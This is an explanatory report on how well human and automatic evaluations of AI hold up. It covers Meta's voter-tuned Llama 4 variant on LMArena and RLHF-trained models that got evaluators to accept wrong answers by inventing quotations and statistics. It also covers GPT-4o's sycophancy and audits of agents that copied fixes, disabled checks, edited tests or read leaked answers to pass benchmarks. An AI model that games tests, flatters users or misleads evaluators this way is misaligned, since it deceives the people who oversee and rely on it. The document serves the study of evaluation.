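Having software mark the errors does not solve the problem yet. On WMT25 texts, Kanojia and colleagues found that the metric xCOMET flagged 6.8 errors per paragraph where a human reader marked 0.7. Its error counts correlated only weakly with human scores (−0.14, against −0.69 for the number of errors that people marked). *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic error marker that gave machine translations corrected by people an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, in the middle of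 the table. The developers could not tell whether their system was right without human judgements. In the human evaluation, the translations written from scratch came first, and the corrected ones came second or eighth, depending on whether the average was over documents or segments.

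## Llama 4 on LMArena: a model tuned to win public votes

LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots, uses human judgements as the benchmark itself, whereas WMT uses them to check an automatic ranking. A model's score on LMArena depends only on how often the public prefers its answers, so a developer can raise the score by pleasing voters. In April 2025 LMArena published more than 2,000 votes on a model that Meta had tuned to please voters, and outsiders could read the answers those voters had chosen.

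### From votes to a ranking

LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of them, for "tie" or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, around 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. LMArena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength ξ and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

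P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards usually convert these into ratings R, on a scale where a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

For example, a model rated 1417 should beat one rated 1317 in 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, of the votes that pick a winner. With a 10-point gap, the higher-rated model should win 51.4% of them. Many models have nearly equal ratings, so a small gain can move a model up several places.

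### The episode of April 2025

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025. In the launch announcement, quoted by the independent AI researcher Simon Willison in *Llama 4*, Meta attributed a score of 1417 on LMArena to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That score put the experimental version in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

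*Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (The Verge, 2025) reports that researchers then found in the fine print of Meta's documentation that this version was not the one Meta had released. Meta had "optimized" the LMArena version "for conversationality". On 8 April LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena would update its policies. LMArena also released the 2,000 battles, with prompts, answers and votes, and added the public version of Maverick to the site. By 12 April the public version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

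A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test sets. He said the uneven quality users were reporting came from early software problems at the services running the models. The Verge notes that LMArena's rules did not explicitly forbid what Meta had done. Willison told its reporter that the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that received it.

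### Choosing among 27 variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 models on LMArena in a single month before releasing Llama 4. LMArena let developers try several variants at once and did not require them to publish every score. Singh and colleagues argue that this inflates ratings, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably a lucky one. They want LMArena to publish all scores permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time.

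LMArena answered that any developer may test variants, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that the effect of luck is small. It calculated that a developer who tests 50 variants gains around 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. A lead of 11 points corresponds to winning 51.6% of decided votes. LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

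This answers the objection about luck but not the one about taste. If 27 variants really differ in how chatty or flattering they are, testing will identify the one voters like most, and new votes will confirm the result. LMArena regards this as a benefit, arguing that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". Both sides have an interest in this dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena sells evaluations to AI developers.

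### What readers found in the answers

People who read the released battles described much the same style, though none gave counts. The Decoder found longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. A commenter on the newsletter thezvi complained that nearly every answer opened by praising the question, that simple questions often got 1,000 words or more, and that the model "never gets to the point". Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reported that voters consistently preferred answers that were too long and often incorrect.

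Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, did count how often the two versions' answers differed in particular traits, although they used an AI annotator. They gave the public version of Maverick the same prompts that the experimental version had answered on LMArena. For each pair of answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which one showed more of a given trait. Their measure, strength, is the share of pairs in which the experimental version showed more of the trait, minus the share in which the public version did. They calculate it by multiplying agreement beyond chance, with chance agreement set at one half, by the share of pairs in which the annotator picked a side.

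| What readers noticed | Trait compared | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More verbose | 0.97 |
| Heavy formatting | More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| Gushing tone | More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Evasion | More avoidant tone | −0.07 |

The experimental version was thus more verbose for at least 97% of the prompts. The count confirms what readers had said about length and formatting. An enthusiastic tone fits the complaint about flattery, though it doesn't directly measure praise. The annotator found an avoidant tone slightly more often in the public version, so the count does not confirm evasion. The commenter's complaint may still be fair, because an answer can take 500 words to reach the point without sounding avoidant.

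These figures show how the two versions differed, but not why people voted as they did. Findeis and colleagues studied voters' preferences in 10,000 ordinary battles from the summer of 2024. Votes favoured structured formatting with a strength of 0.17, verbosity with 0.16 and factual correctness with 0.11. Voters therefore rewarded both the style that Meta's tuning had produced and correct answers. Nobody has published a count of how often the experimental Maverick won with a wrong answer, so Beebom's most serious charge remains an impression. An experiment on models trained with human feedback tests that kind of claim better, because the researchers knew the right answers.

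### Did the voters choose badly?

Surge AI, a company that sells expert data labelling to AI developers, analysed 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, while the losing answer pointed out the difference. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In another example, voters preferred an answer that placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

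Surge also criticises the experimental Maverick's reply to "what time is it?", which was full of bullet points, bold text and emojis but did not give the time. A chatbot without a clock can't give the time, so the model should have said that in one sentence.

The individual examples are convincing, but the 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. Surge does not explain how it chose the votes, who read them, what instructions the readers had, whether they knew which answer had won, or how often they agreed with one another. The sample is large enough, since 500 randomly chosen votes would give a margin of error of about four percentage points. But two people choosing between A and B by coin toss would disagree 50% of the time. Taken literally, Surge's figure means that votes are no better than chance at predicting which answer a careful reader would prefer. The rate could also be this high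 because Surge picked suspicious votes, or because its readers called many battles a tie.

Surge AI has since launched a competing leaderboard, Antidote, on which experts grade answers in their own fields and may spend hours on one response. In an example from its launch post, a model answered a question about dopamine receptors with citations that linked to real medical papers. The experts opened the papers and found that they had nothing to do with the model's claims. A voter who only looked at the answer could not have noticed this. However, the post gives no measurement to support its repeated statement that LMArena's visitors vote after two seconds.

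Some published evidence supports the voters. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students re-judge random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students did not know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes per battle checking facts with a search engine. *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check on BioMotion Arena, where models write code that animates a human figure as moving dots. Two researchers judged 150 battles that participants from a recruited group of 53 had already voted on.

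The table gives the percentage of battles on which two judges agreed. The last column estimates how often a voter and an expert would agree by chance. If a voter picks the stronger model with probability p and an expert picks it with probability q, they agree by chance with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For the first row and the first expert, this is 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75%. The estimates ignore ties.

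| Battles | Voters and each expert | The two experts | Voters and each expert, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B | 72.8, 77.8 | 89.8 | 75, 73 |
| GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8, 83.1 | 79.4 | 67, 71 |
| Animations: o3 and Qwen3-32B | 84.3, 86.2 | 94.9 | 53, 53 |
| Animations: o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.7, 87.2 | 96.2 | 56, 56 |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. But GPT-4-Turbo was so much better than Llama-2-13B that even careless voters would have agreed with the experts about three times in four, and the actual voters did little better. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. This is close to Surge's complaint, though on a much smaller scale.

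Agreement in BioMotion Arena was far above chance, but the task suits quick judgements because anyone can see whether a figure walks like a person, and there are no facts to check. The result shows that non-experts can judge well what is visible at a glance, not that they can spot a false sentence partway through a confident answer.

Voters and experts in both studies still agreed on which model was better overall. Voters' occasional mistakes have little effect on a ranking if they affect all models equally, because they average out over thousands of votes, but they distort it if they consistently favour something a developer can add to every answer, such as length or a confident tone.

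### Correcting for style

Careful reading of every vote is not practical. At four minutes per battle, the 137,113 votes in a recent French study would take more than 9,000 hours. Style control is a cheaper alternative that needs no readers. It adds measurable features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the amount of bold text, and each γ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The β values, which become the adjusted ratings, reflect voters' preferences after controlling for these features.

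The Decoder reported that the experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth with LMArena's style control switched on. The public version ranked 32nd, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the difference between the two. LMArena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and tone to the style-control formula, and the experimental Maverick fell again. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The correction covers only features that someone has thought to measure, and reading the answers is one way to find others.

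The most detailed recent test is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analysed votes on 116 models in Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for which models wrote the two answers and for their other formatting. That would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 54% if the answers were otherwise equal. The effect fell to 11% after also controlling for length and language, because long answers tend to contain more bold text. Answers with a more varied vocabulary also had 17% higher odds of winning.

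Full style control moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Zilinskas and colleagues then compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from tests that do not depend on votes. For the 38 models they could match, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after full style control. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, and several of the models that moved most were not among the 38. Still, there is no sign that style control brought the ranking closer to ability. The raw correlation is also hard to reconcile with the idea that votes are little better than random.

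Stronger models may format their answers better, in which case style control removes part of what makes them good. Or formatting may win votes whatever the answer says. The French researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using records of past votes, and say that this would take an experiment that changes only the presentation. They recommend publishing both rankings. Neither ranking identifies false answers, because the formula has no term for whether an answer is true.

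### Error or taste

Voters can reasonably prefer a pleasant answer, since headings and bold text can make it easier to use and many people like a friendly tone. LMArena defines its purpose in terms of such preferences, saying that a model "just has to be better, in the eyes of the community". By that standard, tuning a chatbot to please voters is ordinary product improvement.

Experts share much of the public's preference for verbose answers. Findeis and colleagues also examined a dataset in which experts, non-experts and an AI judge had compared the same pairs of answers. The preference for the more verbose answer measured 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgements, 0.37 in both non-expert sets and 0.38 for the AI judge. Replacing the public with experts, using the same voting method, would therefore weaken the reward for length only slightly. In machine translation, by contrast, professionals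 using the same scale as crowd workers reversed parts of the ranking.

The votes that Surge criticises are different because they concern facts. Someone who asks about cake pans presumably wants the cake to fit, and would change their vote on learning that the winning answer was wrong, whereas someone who enjoys emojis would not change theirs on learning how many the answer contained. A rough test of whether a vote was an error would therefore be to tell the voter what a careful reader found and see whether they change their vote. Neither Surge nor LMArena has reported trying this.

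Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million LMArena votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, even among the same voters. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. The public's comparisons are therefore more consistent than Surge's description suggests, although voters can also consistently overlook the same errors.

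Meta's use of the score was misleading even if every vote reflected a legitimate preference. The company advertised the score of 1417 in its launch announcement for Maverick, but developers who downloaded the model got a version that LMArena voters liked much less.

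## Models trained on human approval: errors that evaluators accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators answers and programs whose correctness the researchers knew, and counted how many wrong ones the evaluators accepted. After training on human approval, the models were about as accurate as before, but evaluators accepted many more of their wrong outputs.

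Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method that starts with people rating or comparing a model's outputs. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people will like an output. They then adjust the first model by trial and error so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. If raters tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, the reward model learns not to lower its predicted ratings for it.

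### Two tasks with known answers

For question answering, the researchers used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model, Meta's Llama-2-7B, had to choose an option and argue for it. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on human verdicts on such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on votes from LMArena.

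For programming, the researchers used APPS, a collection of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers simulated human approval by rewarding the model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators. True correctness correlated with evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

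The evaluators were better prepared than most crowd workers. Thirty-five native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers, and ten students who knew Python judged the programs. The researchers had hired 65 people and kept these 45 after a training round. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. Each task had a sample of 250 questions.

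### More approval without more accuracy

| | QuALITY, reward from verdicts on arguments | QuALITY, reward from LMArena votes | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In their summary, Wen and colleagues report that the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points (65.1 − 41.0 and 47.9 − 29.6). The relative increase was about 60% in both cases.

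Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers to questions like those in QuALITY. At the rates in the first column, evaluators would accept 41 of them before the model's training and 65 after. If the model also gave 100 right answers and evaluators accepted those at the same rate as before, its approval rate over all 200 would rise by 12 points, although it gave no more right answers.

Approval actually rose by only half that amount, while evaluators' error rate rose by 15.6 points, to worse than chance. Since the model's accuracy had barely changed, training had probably led evaluators to reject more correct answers as well as accept more wrong ones.

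The acceptance rates for wrong outputs come from around 100 questions in each comparison that both versions of the model got wrong, so each rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The increases are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions, but their exact size is uncertain. The programming result also depends on only ten people, nine of whom made more errors after the model was trained on human approval (p = 0.049).

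Evaluators put in no less effort with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the other version).

### What the evaluators had accepted

The researchers then read the outputs alongside the evaluators' written reasons. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, both versions wrongly chose the option that publishers would gain money. The original version gave a loose general argument, while the trained version added quotations full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

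Checking quotations did not always help evaluators catch errors. In answering a question about a science-fiction story, the trained model quoted lines suggesting that the planet's rulers were aliens, when the correct answer was robots. The trained model also usually defended one option throughout, while the original model's errors were more often obvious. In one case, the original model began by defending option A and ended by defending B, which an evaluator noticed at once.

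The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators struggled to follow them and relied on tests instead. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its clear structure let evaluators locate the error.

The trained programs also contained fewer of the slips that evaluators look for first. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk can give change to everyone in a queue. The original program looked back one and two places in the queue, which fails for the people at the front, and evaluators spotted this easily. The trained program had no such obvious error. It passed all five tests that an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator accepted it although it was wrong.

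This second reading was also manual inspection, and the researchers could explain the mistakes because they knew which verdicts were wrong. Developers who spot-check a new model usually don't know this, and Wen and colleagues warn that these developers could be misled just as the evaluators were.

### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise the main objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the question-answering model received only the first 482 tokens of each passage during training. GPT-4o judged that these shortened passages lacked the information needed for the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward models received none of the passage. The question-answering model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could not recognise it, so training could reward little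 except how plausible an answer sounded.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original training result with the LMArena reward, in which the predicted rating rose and accuracy did not. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference in accuracy, but not all of the original result. They also found milder truncation in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but did not rerun that experiment.

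Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real raters can't check long texts either. That is a reasonable way to study flawed supervision, but their paper doesn't mention this choice and presents the training as standard practice. One of their own experiments also suggests that the reward was the cause. When they rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

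The objection weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models more than it weakens the finding about evaluators. The evaluators had the full passage and still accepted more wrong answers, whatever had led the model to write them. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. The models were also small and from 2023, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems.

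Other experiments have found similar effects without this training setup. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a single AI adviser argued for one answer to a QuALITY question. As the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became less accurate, because the selection helped advisers arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language. That study measured misleading language rather than errors that readers missed.

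### Why reading the outputs was not enough

Wen's evaluators read individual outputs, could consult the source and had a financial incentive to be right, but they had only about three minutes. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read. The correct answers in the *QuALITY* (2021) dataset were set by people who read without a time limit. In a separate check for the dataset, people who had only 45 seconds with the passage could answer only about half of the questions. Wen and colleagues never varied their limit, so their results don't show how many of the errors evaluators would have caught with more time.

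The time a reader needs also depends on how the output is written. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution to a school mathematics problem. When the researchers trained a model only to reach correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. When the researchers rewarded solutions that a much smaller model could check, the solutions stayed as easy to judge as before training. The model trained this way solved more problems than before training, but fewer than the one trained only for correctness.

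Explanations can help or mislead, and the difference may be whether readers can check them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose science and mathematics problems too hard for their participants to solve. Their published figures imply these acceptance rates:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
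|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people accept more of both correct and incorrect answers, while arguments on both sides helped them tell the two apart. However, with 25 people per condition, each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, too few to establish a six-point difference in the share of incorrect answers accepted.

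On questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, explanations had a better effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that participants corrected 27.5% of an AI's wrong answers when they saw only the answer, and 47.5% when they also saw its explanation. With the explanation, they also agreed with more of its right answers. LSAT questions contain all the information needed to solve them, so a careful reader can find the flaw in a bad explanation. Even with explanations, participants failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

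Giving raters evidence found by an AI seems safer than giving them its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online raters check facts in answers by Google's Gemini. On the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was least certain, raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quotations found by the AI raised this to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right but made raters less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall.

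Practice also seemed to help, as unaided accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% when the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, although some of the weaker raters may have left in the meantime. By then, the quotations no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

Experts accept errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI's assessments of teaching videos. Experts who reviewed the assessments caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct assessments. AI judges have the same weakness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 of them and found that a plausible explanation lowered their average rejection rate for wrong answers by about 13 percentage points. However, two of the models, Gemini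 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

### When experts and approval disagree

In one case at OpenAI, expert testers noticed a problem that user approval did not reveal. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

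The testers had not identified flattery as the problem. Some were more worried about the tone and style, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. A vague impression was easy to overrule when the numbers were good. OpenAI has since said it will block releases based on such impressions, even when user trials look favourable.

Specific errors are harder to dismiss, if someone can find them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI system for checking mathematical papers. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven AI-generated papers that OpenAI had released after an internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, three reviews by ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex found nothing wrong with a repaired proof, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it. A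 mathematician can confirm such an error by checking the flagged step, which takes far less work than searching the whole proof.

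## AI agents: reading the record of how a task was solved

An AI agent is a model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, code editor or web search. Most agent benchmarks use automatic tests rather than human raters to decide whether the agent succeeded. The evidence on agents is therefore about what inspection adds to automatic test results rather than to human ratings.

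### What a pass mark leaves out

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, contains 500 real problems that open-source developers have since fixed. The agent starts from the code as it was before the fix, and its patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. An agent that submits the same lines as the human developer may have worked out the fix itself or copied the published one. Even an expert couldn't tell which from the patch alone, but someone who reads the transcript usually can, because it records the commands the agent ran and their output.

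The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this kind of shortcut "solution contamination" and uses "grader gaming" for solutions that pass the automatic test without doing the intended work. In one of CAISI's examples, an agent had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, and it switched off the check instead. An expert could have caught that by reading only the patch.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. This is their reply to people who would count a clever shortcut as a success because finding it also shows ability. An agent that copied an old fix has given no evidence that it can repair a new bug, which has no published fix to copy.

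### CAISI's review of its own evaluations

In late 2025 CAISI searched for cheating in transcripts it had collected for other purposes. Hamin and Edelman define exploiting a gap in a task's design as cheating only if the solution "subverts the validity of the measurement". They don't count unexpected but legitimate solutions or failed attempts. The table shows how often cheating led to a successful solution. CAISI describes these rates as lower bounds.

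| Benchmark | Intended task | Shortcut | Share of all logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a hidden string by solving a security puzzle | Finding a published solution online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug | Looking up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug | Removing checks or writing code that only suits the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Exploit a particular software flaw | Crashing the server in some other way | 4.8% |

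These rates are low, and a few models account for most of the cases. On Cybench, GPT-5 cheated successfully three times and OpenAI's o3 once. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks by gaming the grader, which would have raised its score by about one percentage point. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks. CAISI used only 15 tasks from that benchmark, so a few faulty ones could affect the result considerably.

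Failed attempts were much more common, though a pass mark doesn't show them. Every model that CAISI checked for guessing tried to guess the hidden string on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the benchmark restores the tests before grading.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes using three AI reviewers because there were too many transcripts for people to read. Each reviewer received the transcript, the official result, the intended solution, and a list of known shortcuts with examples and an "other" category for anything not listed. It rated its confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10 and cited the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed every case in which the cheating succeeded. These checks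 make false accusations unlikely, but CAISI doesn't estimate how many cases the reviewers missed.

### From 0.3% to 37% on the same benchmark

Two later audits of Cybench found far more cheating. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026) used Meerkat, an AI auditor that groups similar transcripts before searching them, and confirmed its findings by hand. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty tasks and audited every transcript.

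| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Successes due to cheating, as a share of all logs | 0.3% |
| Stein and colleagues | Successful runs that involved cheating | 16 of 464 (3.4%) |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule against cheating | Successful runs with any sign of cheating | 78 of 210 (37.1%) |

The percentages differ partly because the teams calculated them and defined cheating differently. CAISI divided the number of cheating cases by all logs, while the other two teams divided it by successful runs only, which gives a higher percentage. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted a web search as cheating if the query named the competition or the puzzle, whether or not the agent then downloaded a solution. Their agents had web search tools, and in this condition their instructions didn't forbid looking for the answer. It is debatable whether using a permitted tool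 is cheating, but using it to look for the answer makes the score useless as a measure of hacking skill.

The 78 suspicious passes also don't show that the models lacked the skill to solve those tasks honestly. When Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the tasks with a strict warning against cheating, clean passes rose from 132 to 174. The models could therefore apparently have solved at least 42 more tasks honestly, over half the number they had passed with signs of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest example. Without a rule against cheating, it passed 19 tasks, only eight of them cleanly, and the researchers describe its score as inflated 2.4 times. With a milder rule against cheating, it passed 20, all cleanly, so its original score hardly overstated what it could do. This holds even though each model attempted each task only once per condition, which means a difference of four tasks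 or fewer for a single model could be due to chance.

A transcript can thus show that a pass is poor evidence of ability without showing that the ability is missing. This matters when evaluators decide how to score a run that involved cheating. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent setup. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. These were the estimates:

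| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure guards against an inflated score, but it can underrate a model that would have succeeded without cheating. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

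Developers can cheat too. Stein and colleagues examined 364 transcripts from the top entry on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The software around the model gave it a file of notes, which for two tasks clearly contained the exact answers. In one transcript, the agent copied the answer from the file and then "verified" it against the same file. When the researchers replaced every result whose transcript mentioned the file with the result of the next-best entry using the same model, the pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7% and the entry dropped from first place to 14th. This drop may overstate the effect, since the file did not demonstrably contain the answer to every affected task. No one could have found the problem from the final answers, because they were correct.

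### Code that passes its tests but not a review

METR has also had people review code that passed automatic tests. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, including four that had passed, and found that none was ready for the project to use.

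All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and two had other problems with code quality. One failed to implement the core function correctly even though it passed every test. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each passing solution, about a third of the time the original developers needed for the tasks. The reviewers did not work on these projects, and METR calls the time estimates very rough.

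The reviewers also checked whether the agent had done the work itself. In several runs, it had found the human developer's solution online, and METR excluded these runs from the analysis. Reading only the code would have been particularly misleading for these runs, because a copied solution that the project has already accepted should look better than an honest attempt.

In a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026), four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 issues. They said whether they would accept each patch and gave the main reason for each rejection. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI, and it mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary.

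METR gives the average gap between the models' test pass rate p and the maintainers' acceptance rate m in two forms. The raw gap is 34.9 percentage points. It shrinks to 24.2 if the acceptance rate is divided by the 68% for human patches:

p − m = 34.9

p − m / 0.68 = 24.2

Solving these gives m ≈ 23% and p ≈ 58%. The maintainers thus accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests and 68% of the human ones, so the AI acceptance rate was about 58% of the human rate. METR summarizes this as maintainers not accepting roughly half of the passing patches, even after adjusting for the variation in their decisions.

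The reasons for rejection were poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to solve the original problem. Only the last is close to benchmark gaming, because the patch passed without solving the problem. Verbose code that ignores a project's conventions may still fix the bug, and the test was never meant to measure style. In that case the benchmark is sound, but people overestimate the model if they take a 58% pass rate to mean it produces usable work 58% of the time.

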